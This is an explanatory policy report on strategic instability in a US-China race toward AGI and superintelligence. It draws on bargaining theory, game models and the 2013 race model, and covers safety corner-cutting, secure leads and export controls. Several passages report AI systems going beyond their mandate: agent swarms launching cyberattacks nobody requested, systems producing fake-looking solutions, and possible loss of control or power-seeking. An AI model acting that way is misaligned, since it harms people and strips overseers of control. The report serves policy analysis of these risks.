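# Strategic instability when several states near decisive AI capability and none can verify the others' progress

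## Background: decisive advantage, stability and verification

Strategic instability over artificial intelligence (AI) is the danger that states competing to build advanced AI will rush, spy, sabotage or attack because each fears what another may soon be able to do. Most writers have in mind the United States and China, which both hold nuclear weapons. The main concerns are artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches capable people at most mental work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far surpass them. Some officials and researchers think the first state to build such a system could dominate all the others. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It is still unclear whether being first would bring such dominance, but governments may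 act before anyone knows, and each will have to guess how close its rivals are.

### Decisive advantage

In this report, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals and keep them from catching up. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz, a critic of the case for racing who wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the standard changes over time, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Domination may also be harder to achieve than destruction, because the dominant power has to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

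*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the narrower term "decisive military advantage" for the superiority that ASI might give its first developer over states without it. In the paper's account, the gain must come in a sudden leap, because rivals who saw gradual progress could build their own systems or interfere in time. The technology must also undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

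A state can be powerful without meeting either standard. It might be strong enough to win a war at heavy cost, or to bargain from a better position, and still be unable to dictate terms. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where a far stronger country failed to impose the governments it wanted. These wars give good reason to doubt that a lead in AI would bring domination, but weaker reason to expect calm. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about much in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, but one contributor, Karl Mueller, makes a point that applies to all their views: stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and a mistaken fear can start a war as well as a correct one.

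### Why a promise of restraint does not reassure

A state close to such a lead could sincerely promise never to abuse it, and a rival might still be frightened. A puzzle posed by the political scientist Fearon (1995) in *Rationalist Explanations for War* helps explain why. He asked why rational governments ever fight, since war is costly and there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them $20. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each state, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

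Part of Fearon's answer is private information. If both states feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to preserve surprise. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew far more about both armies, but it could not use that knowledge to persuade Russia, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the war plan would have ruined it.

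A government with a powerful unreleased AI model would face the same bind. An unsupported claim to have one would prove nothing, and a full demonstration might help a rival copy it or prepare against it. Even honest disclosure might leave the two sides in disagreement. Fearon distinguishes disagreements caused by secrets from those that arise when analysts interpret the same complicated evidence differently, and AI can cause both kinds. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call current assessments of AI capability imprecise and often inaccurate, and expect different parties to draw different conclusions about the balance of power.

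A bargain can also fail because of the commitment problem, in which a state that will soon be stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength. This problem arises even when nobody hides anything, as a numerical example shows. Two states share a good that yields 1 each year. Each year counts for nine tenths as much as the year before, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war today would cost the declining state 1 and give it an even chance of taking everything, so fighting is worth 5 − 1 = 4. From next year, its rival's chance of victory rises to 80 per cent and stays there. Fighting would then be worth only 2 − 1 = 1 to the declining state, so the rival can demand nine tenths of the good every year and get it.

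To keep the peace, the rising state can offer at most all of this year's yield, worth 1, and one tenth of the yield each year after that, worth another 0.9. It will have no reason to give more once it is stronger. The total of 1.9 is less than half of what the declining state expects from war, so the declining state attacks. Had the odds stayed even, peace would have been worth 4.6 to the declining state, which is more than war. In Fearon's general form, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight on the following year.

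Two parts of this result matter for AI. First, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown strong, even if it does not expect an invasion. Second, better intelligence does not help, because both sides in the example already know everything. A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case, with p₂ close to 1. Fearon's solution is for the rising state to limit or hand over some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they allowed each other compensating gains in territory.

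Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are also commitment problems. This bears on the objection that states cannot bargain over world dominance because they cannot share it. Neither mechanism makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, treats his conditions as necessary for war but not sufficient. In Fearon's own account of 1914, fear of Russia's growth made Berlin much readier to risk war, but German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

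### Stability, the security dilemma and two kinds of attack

Strategic stability is a condition in which no state gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to build new weapons. Katzke and Futerman trace the idea, which comes from nuclear arms control, to a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union sought to remove the incentives for a nuclear first strike by giving priority to weapons that could survive one. If a state can always retaliate, its rivals gain little from a surprise attack and it has little reason to fear one. AI that might locate missile submarines or stop incoming warheads causes alarm because it could take away a state's ability to retaliate.

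Instability can also arise without any state wanting it. In a security dilemma, what one state does to be safer makes others less safe, so they respond and all end up worse off. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size inevitably threatened every other country with trade or colonies overseas. Jervis thinks the strongest driver of the dilemma is how much a state loses if it trusts a rival who then cheats. States that can survive being cheated can wait and see. If falling behind in AI meant permanent subjection, no state could safely wait, and even ambiguous signs of a rival's progress would call for a response.

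A frightened state may attack preemptively, to forestall a blow it believes is imminent, or preventively, to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as in the worked example above. Preemption depends on the advantage of striking first. Fearon argues that peace cannot enforce itself if striking first rather than second improves a state's chances of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If a state would win 70 per cent of the time by attacking and 30 per cent by waiting, peace is safe only while war would cost the two sides together at least 40 per cent of what is at stake. He doubts that leaders often face such a stark choice, and finds preventive motives more common in history. Writers on AI use the terms loosely. Katzke and Futerman call a strike on data centres before ASI exists "preemptive", though by these definitions it would be preventive.

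### What a state would need to know

Verification means checking that a rival is doing what it says, using methods it accepts or cannot block. With nuclear arms, much of the job is counting. A satellite can photograph a missile silo and an inspector can visit it, and ten more silos mean roughly ten more missiles. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A government trying to judge a rival's AI programme would want to know about at least five things.

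Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, is the most visible input to AI progress. Katzke and Futerman expect that an ASI project would need data centres too large to hide. But a photograph of the building does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers. Algorithmic progress is even harder to observe, because a better training method can get more from the same chips without any change visible from outside, and people who know the method can take it with them. Katzke and Futerman concede that large algorithmic gains, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

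A developer can use a model internally before the public hears of it, so a comparison of released products may understate the leader's position or miss a change of leader. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are stored in a file that can be stolen. A thief who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware, whereas a thief who copies a missile design still has to build the missile. Because the owner keeps its own copy of the weights, it may not know that it has lost its lead. Safety practice is perhaps the hardest to observe, because a rival would have to watch over time which tests the developers ran, what they did about bad results, and whether they would stop if told to hurry. A one-day visit could miss this.

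More access would answer many of these questions, but states resist granting it. Katzke and Futerman draw on earlier work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because of a tradeoff: inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance but not so much that they endanger the state they inspect. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian forms are often identical and are used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general, but argue that a dedicated ASI project would be distinguishable from ordinary uses. Whether arms control could work for ASI therefore depends partly on what such a project would look like in practice.

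### Two games

How much verification could achieve depends on what states want, as two simple games illustrate. In both, two states choose at the same time whether to race or hold back. The games are symmetric, so the numbers show only one state's payoffs, with higher numbers better.

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
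| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. A state that knew its rival's choice for certain would still race, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Jervis notes that repeating the game can make cooperation possible, because each side can punish cheating in later rounds. But Fearon observes that such strategies fail where one betrayal can permanently eliminate the victim, which is what a decisive strategic advantage would threaten.

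The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. In this game, both states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they fear the other will. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone 3, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back has an expected value of 4q and racing has an expected value of 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Holding back is therefore better only if q is above one half. Two governments with identical aims and laboratories will both hold back if each thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to do so, and both race if each thinks it is 40 per cent likely.

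Fearon doubts that two states would often fail in this way, since they could talk to each other. But a state that has already decided to race gets 3 if the rival holds back and 1 if the rival races too, so it benefits from giving the same assurances as an honest state. Assurances alone should therefore not change q much, though evidence that the rival cannot fake could.

The threshold depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If holding back alone scores −4 instead of 0, a state needs to be more than 83 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman, who think ASI is a stag hunt (they call it a trust dilemma), give mutual restraint 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and lone restraint 0. With those values, restraint is the better choice if the rival has more than a one in nine chance of holding back, which supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect.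 Yet they also assume that a state ranks being at an adversary's mercy among the worst outcomes. If lone restraint scores −10 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 58 per cent. They could answer that mutual racing should also score very low because it might end in war or in loss of control of the AI, and that would bring the threshold down again. The argument depends on the size of these payoffs, which nobody has measured.

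Planners may also overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, when Russia might build one too. The memorandum recommended building. It covered the cases in which Britain built alone, Russia built alone and both built, but omitted the case in which neither did.

Much of the dispute over AI is about which of these games states are in, or whether either fits. People who think any government would seize a winning lead if it could describe something close to the prisoner's dilemma, while those who think a race would ruin the winner too describe a stag hunt. Formal models of AI races also include the risk that a hurried developer causes a disaster for everyone. A credible threat of sabotage would lower the reward for racing alone, and if no lead can be decisive, falling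 behind is much less harmful than in either table.

These disagreements have produced five views. Some writers hold that racing makes states cut safety first, while others think a secure lead for one side is the safest course. A third group expects the threat of sabotage to restrain states, and a fourth believes that states can agree on limits and verify compliance. A fifth doubts that any state will gain a decisive advantage.

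## The view that racing makes states cut safety first

People who hold this view think a close race is the main danger, whichever state is ahead. A government that might have tested an AI system for a year will test it for a month if it fears a rival is about to finish, and it may then lose control of the system. The pressure to cut testing is strongest when the competitors are nearly level, because saving a little time can then decide who wins.

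### Why safety goes first

A state that holds back its most advanced system for three months of testing loses that time immediately and bears the loss alone. In return, it lowers the chance of an accident that might never have happened. If the accident would have harmed everyone, much of the benefit goes to other countries, including the rival that used the three months to catch up. Cutting chips or engineers would also save money, but it would slow the project, so a hurried government will look for savings in safety work, which nobody misses until something goes wrong.

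*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents an extreme version of this reasoning in a model of a race to AGI. In the model, the risk of catastrophe enters every competitor's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a competitor compares waiting with going ahead. Suppose each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe, hurried development has a 20 per cent chance of causing one, and the rival will hurry in any case. Each state then expects to lose 20 whether or not it hurries, so its choice depends only on the prize for being first, and this would still be true if the catastrophe were ten times worse.

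This result holds only if one state's restraint does not lower the risk. If holding back cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent, because one hurried project is less dangerous than two, it would halve the state's expected loss from catastrophe, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect the state's choice.

A government can also take full account of the risk of catastrophe and still build ASI. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that if it builds ASI now, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that if it refrains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI. It regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as loss of control, so it builds ASI, accepting a 10 per cent risk to human survival to avoid a larger risk of Chinese dominance.

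### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the argument with n teams, which could be states or companies. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. Subtracting s represents the safety-performance tradeoff, the assumption that effort or time spent on safety slows a team down. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

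A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much worse a rival's success is for the team than its own. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and call the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without tempting the runner-up to overtake. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must accept a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win and succeed with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up receives 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

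s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. At e = 1, a lead of 0.8 allows safety of 0.8 and leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.2 allows safety of only 0.2 and leaves an 80 per cent chance. If a leader with the smaller lead tried to keep safety at 0.6, the runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, which would give it nearly a 40 per cent chance of success instead of none. With enmity at 0.5, the same lead of 0.2 would allow safety of 0.4.

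In this version of the model, the most capable team wins whether teams cut safety or all take full precautions. Averaged over all possible capabilities, each team has an equal chance of winning, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in applying the model to companies. With two teams and µ = e = 1, each can expect a payoff of 1/2 if both take full precautions and 1/6 if they race. Once the teams know their positions, though, an agreement on full safety would guarantee that the runner-up loses, so the runner-up has the most reason to break it.

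This part of the argument has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a player's position in the race affects how safely it plays. But the game was short and stylised, and the finding came from exploratory analysis, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

The gap between the two most capable teams is µ/(n + 1) on average, so when µ is no larger than e, the chance of disaster averaged over all possible leads is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). With µ = e = 1, two teams have an average gap of one third and a two in three chance of disaster. With five teams, the average gap shrinks to one sixth and the chance of disaster rises to five in six. When µ is larger than e, some leaders are far enough ahead to take full precautions. Because safety cannot go above 1, the formula must then add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

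| Range of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 45% |

When µ is larger, skill matters more relative to cutting corners, because a team can gain at most 1 by dropping every precaution. If µ is close to 0, skill hardly matters and the teams take no precautions. Only the ratio of µ to enmity, e, affects these results, so halving enmity does as much good as doubling µ. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines µ, while governments can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects, which also removes a competitor. They also found that the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

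Nobody has measured µ or e for real countries, so the percentages are not forecasts. The direction of the effects is more useful, and other models agree with parts of it. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues shows that splitting an industry among more developers moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses an evolutionary model, in which more successful strategies spread through a population of developers. If ignoring safety doubles a developer's speed in a race that ends early, unsafe development can prevail even though everyone would be better off with safe development. This happens when ignoring safety carries a risk of disaster between 50 and about 83 per cent. Below that range, the extra speed is worth the risk to the group, and above it, safe development spreads without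 intervention.

### The Manhattan Trap

The model assumes that someone will race. Katzke and Futerman ask whether a state should want to. They start by accepting, as supporters of racing do, that ASI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that if both premises hold, a state that races must avoid war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home in order to win. With an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each, it would have only about a 51 per cent chance of avoiding all three.

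Racing risks war because the rival also understands ASI and sees the project as a threat to its survival. Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. The first is that its rivals haven't grasped what ASI means, but then it would have nobody to race against. The second is that it keeps the project secret, which they think is unlikely because rivals can watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers. The third is that its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning that they don't need to attack. That would require a close race, which would leave the leader no time to spare for safety.

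Better security can stop a rival's spies from stealing the research, which would erase the lead. But it does not solve the problem, because a rival that cannot steal the research has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the assumptions behind the case for racing are true, loss of control is both more likely and more harmful, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. A system that could defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat those of the state that built it. The sudden leap in capability that a decisive advantage requires would leave developers little time to check whether control methods designed for weaker systems still worked.

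Even if a state kept control of its ASI, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Americans who favour racing usually want to stop an authoritarian power from dominating the world. Katzke and Futerman reply that an American victory could also end liberal democracy, especially if a small group had built the system quickly and in secret.

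This is a strong argument against anyone who holds both premises, but it does not apply to those who doubt that ASI would be decisive. It also shows only that a race is bad for both sides, not that either side should hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with a payoff table. The paper starts with a prisoner's dilemma and lowers the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the catastrophic risks of a race. The payoffs are then the same as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, so each state still does better by racing.

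To make restraint attractive, they add that a lead may not bring dominance and that racing makes a state's rival more likely to race. They also set aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than defeat, which would be another reason not to race. Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt avoids the problem, but a government will prefer mutual restraint to racing alone only if it believes winning would endanger it too.

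### War, defeat and loss of control

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects corner-cutting because safe AI is hard to build. His argument does not depend on ASI or on any state winning outright. Developers train their systems on more data than people can review, and they cannot reliably explain how the resulting systems work. Much training now rewards systems for solving problems by trial and error, and a system may learn to produce something that only looks like a solution. Finding such faults takes time that competitors are reluctant to spend. Brundage already sees companies cutting corners, including by shortening outside testing.

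Brundage fears several kinds of crisis. In a "flash war", automated military systems would respond to each other faster than people could follow, as trading programs did in the stock market's flash crash of 2010. A state might attack to stop a rival's project, someone might use AI to carry out a catastrophic biological or cyber attack, or a developer might lose control of its system. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up contacts between their armed forces. Brundage thinks the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. He forecast that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If progress is slower, governments will have longer to prepare, though their developers will still be tempted to cut corners.

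In the same volume, Sarah Kreps draws the opposite conclusion about speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell what their rivals can do, so faster development could make the world more stable if states were open about it. Her proposal needs both speed and openness, but a government afraid of losing has good reasons to be secretive.

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of racing. A state may lose the race, since at most one can win. It may provoke a war. Or humanity may lose control of AI, a risk with no precedent in earlier arms races. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not destroy the programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They still think an attack is possible, especially if one side could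 see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

Doubts about war make the argument depend more on loss of control, for which the evidence is unsettled. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such a system might not gain power, and experts disagree about whether developers would notice the problem in time. But the case against racing can hold even if loss of control is unlikely, as long as haste makes it more likely and the harm would be enormous.

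Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time and money for work on control. They also expect it to make cooperation on safety research harder, and secrecy to prevent a proper public debate. Even if every state tried to be careful, the least cautious could end up deciding for everyone, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse". If five projects independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe to release, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is, the chance that at least one releases it is about 41 per cent. More competitors therefore increase the danger from honest mistakes as well as from haste.

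How much risk a government accepts will depend on how it regards defeat. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. In the 2013 model, this attitude would mean an enmity of at least 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

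The race may not have properly begun. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they blame American companies and officials for much of the talk of a race. They point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own controls on chip exports, which would be odd for a government determined to win. They worry that talk of a race could persuade Beijing to join one. But a Chinese project might be secret, so the lack of public signs is only modest evidence that no such project exists.

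### Where the model is too simple

In the 2013 model each team chooses its level of safety once, but real developers choose again with every new system and can respond to their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can each change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety knowledge advances separately from the firms' technology. Whenever the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can sometimes sustain a slower pace, and are more likely to do so if safety research moves quickly, the hazard is high, and they care a good deal about the future.

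This is more hopeful than a single choice, but the danger remains. Racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development at full speed. If two companies slow down together and one cheats, the other can usually respond the next month, but a state facing a rival's decisive strategic advantage might be unable to respond.

The original model also assumes that even the smallest lead in performance settles who wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the outcome a matter of chance. If both sides pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ measures technological uncertainty. If the lead is 0.2 and the rival pauses, racing raises the frontrunner's chance of winning from 73 to 85 per cent when σ is 0.2, but only from 55 to 59 per cent when σ is 1. These figures use the paper's assumption that a racing state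 keeps safety at 0.85. When luck matters a lot, racing improves a state's chances only slightly, so governments that exaggerate how decisive a small lead would be may give up safety for little gain.

Another assumption, that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, probably makes the model too optimistic. The model assumes this on the grounds that a team with a disastrous AI has in effect won. In the earlier example with e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 because the runner-up has dropped its precautions entirely. If the runner-up's system could also do serious damage, the chance of disaster would be well above 80 per cent. Repeated versions of the model often keep a similar rule. In the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), both players build up risk each time they choose unsafe development, but only the player who finishes ahead has to face it.

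A hurried victory might also begin a longer period of risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first AGI might behave well and a more powerful successor might not, or that people might misuse AGI years after its developers had learned to control it.

### When safety work makes a system more useful

The most serious objection to the model is that it subtracts s from c, although some safety work makes AI better at its job. A coding system that hides its failures is dangerous, but it also works badly, so its developer has good reason to fix it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls verification a "primary production technology" for companies. Verification here means checking what AI systems have done, not whether a state has kept an agreement. The paper notes that the first AI products to spread widely were those whose output people could check in seconds,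 such as chat, images and short pieces of code. An army would also gain from checking, since commanders cannot rely on a weapon that may misread its orders.

A small change to the 2013 model shows how much this could matter. Suppose only precautions beyond a safety level of 0.5 slow a team down. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can now keep safety at 0.7, because even a rival that drops every precaution that slows it down cannot overtake the leader. The chance of disaster falls from 80 to 30 per cent without any treaty or goodwill. The remaining risk is still dreadful, because the leader still cuts precautions that would slow it down.

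Catalini and colleagues argue that AI's ability to do long, hard tasks is improving faster than people's ability to check the results. Companies then have an incentive to use systems they have not verified, because they keep the gains while much of the risk falls on others. The researchers think that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, since the two systems may have the same blind spots. Their argument concerns companies, but a government that believed it was losing a race would have a similar incentive.

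People who favour speed also argue that safety research may need the most advanced systems, both to study and to use as researchers, so slowing down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this point seriously but reply that a race shortens the time available at every stage. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Laws, treaties and public institutions also take time to adapt, and better AI can speed this up only so much.

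Proponents of this view add that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which help only if somebody is willing to stop when a system fails. A state can run good tests and still deploy a system that fails them because its rival is a month behind. Stopping does little to improve the product, so it is likely to remain a disadvantage in the race even if most other safety work improves the product enough to justify the effort.

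States could lower some of the remaining cost by sharing what they learn. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The case for sharing methods of controlling AI is similar, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. But a method that makes AI more reliable may also make it more useful to an army, whereas a permissive action link does not make a warhead more powerful. States may be most willing to do this kind of safety work for themselves and least willing to share it.

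## The view that a secure lead is the safest course

In the 2013 race model, the leader can keep its safety at Δ/e (its lead divided by enmity), so a leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. People who want the United States to build a secure lead over China reason similarly. They often accept that a close race would be dangerous and conclude that the United States should get far enough ahead to avoid one.

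### A margin for safety

Suppose the United States could build AGI in 12 months by hurrying, while China would need 24. The United States could then add almost a year of testing and still finish first. If China could also finish in 12 months, every extra month of testing would put the United States a month behind. A lead therefore gives the leading state time to work on safety without falling behind.

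Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for a lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In a passage quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. He also argued that with a healthy lead, the United States could give some of it up if necessary to get safety right.

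Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, argue that the case for it rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gains that advantage, and another state is racing or probably will. Supporters of racing usually fear that an authoritarian winner would abolish free elections and entrench its control, and they think a democracy would be less likely to abuse the same power.

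A lead may also become more valuable if AI takes over much of AI research. If research ran ten times as fast as today, a state three months ahead would lead by as much progress as now takes two and a half years. But it would have only those three months to test systems far more powerful than any it had handled before.

### Winning quickly or spending the lead

Supporters of a lead disagree about what to do with it. Some want to win as quickly as possible. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style programme with that aim, and the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan. Rendall and colleagues note that in September 2026 Donald Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also dismissed calls for his administration to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United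 States, according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Others want to widen the lead and then use part of it to slow down. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, makes the fullest recent case for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Two developments persuaded him that companies must slow down. First, AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

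He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. Today's models do show it, and he believes "even an extra year or two" of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want companies to stop training models.

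Under Amodei's three-step plan, each company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its competitors do. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that he accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

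Amodei and Trump both want to keep China behind, but the safety-margin argument supports only Amodei's position. A government that uses a 12-month lead to finish 12 months early leaves none of it for testing, so its system may be no safer than if it had had no lead. Supporters of a quick win need other arguments, such as the danger of a Chinese victory or the benefits of having AGI sooner.

### Export controls

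Governments can restrict chips more easily than ideas. A developer also needs chips to run a finished model on a large scale, so chip controls could slow even a rival that steals American models. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects computing power would be the main limit on what such a rival could do with them.

In January 2026, Amodei argued that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If he is right, the controls only have to work until then. In September he urged Washington to block sales to China of both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, to act against smugglers, and to curb Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*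 (Stan, 2026). The equipment matters because a country that cannot buy chips will try to make its own.

Washington's policy in September 2026 was looser than this. NDTV reports that the Trump administration still blocked exports of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, but was open to selling China Nvidia's less advanced H200. Beijing had avoided buying the H200 to develop its own industry. The administration had held back from tougher action against smuggling through Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies could still rent the best American chips remotely from data centres there. Washington also had to consider retaliation, because China can restrict the rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

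Chips are also only one way to catch up. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic argued in July 2026 that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. Anthropic called for tighter export controls to extend the American lead. NDTV says that China has continuously narrowed the gap despite the restrictions. However, the gap might have closed faster without them.

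### How much of the lead a country could spend

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that each month of American delay would shorten the US lead by less than a month, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones. They can distil American models, copy proven techniques, and buy training material cheaply once it is a few months old. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist sheltered from the wind by the rider ahead. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would lose some of this help.

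The research organisation Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for longer before release. It also cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which reports that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors. Based on past AI progress from added computing power, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets China close about half of that lead.

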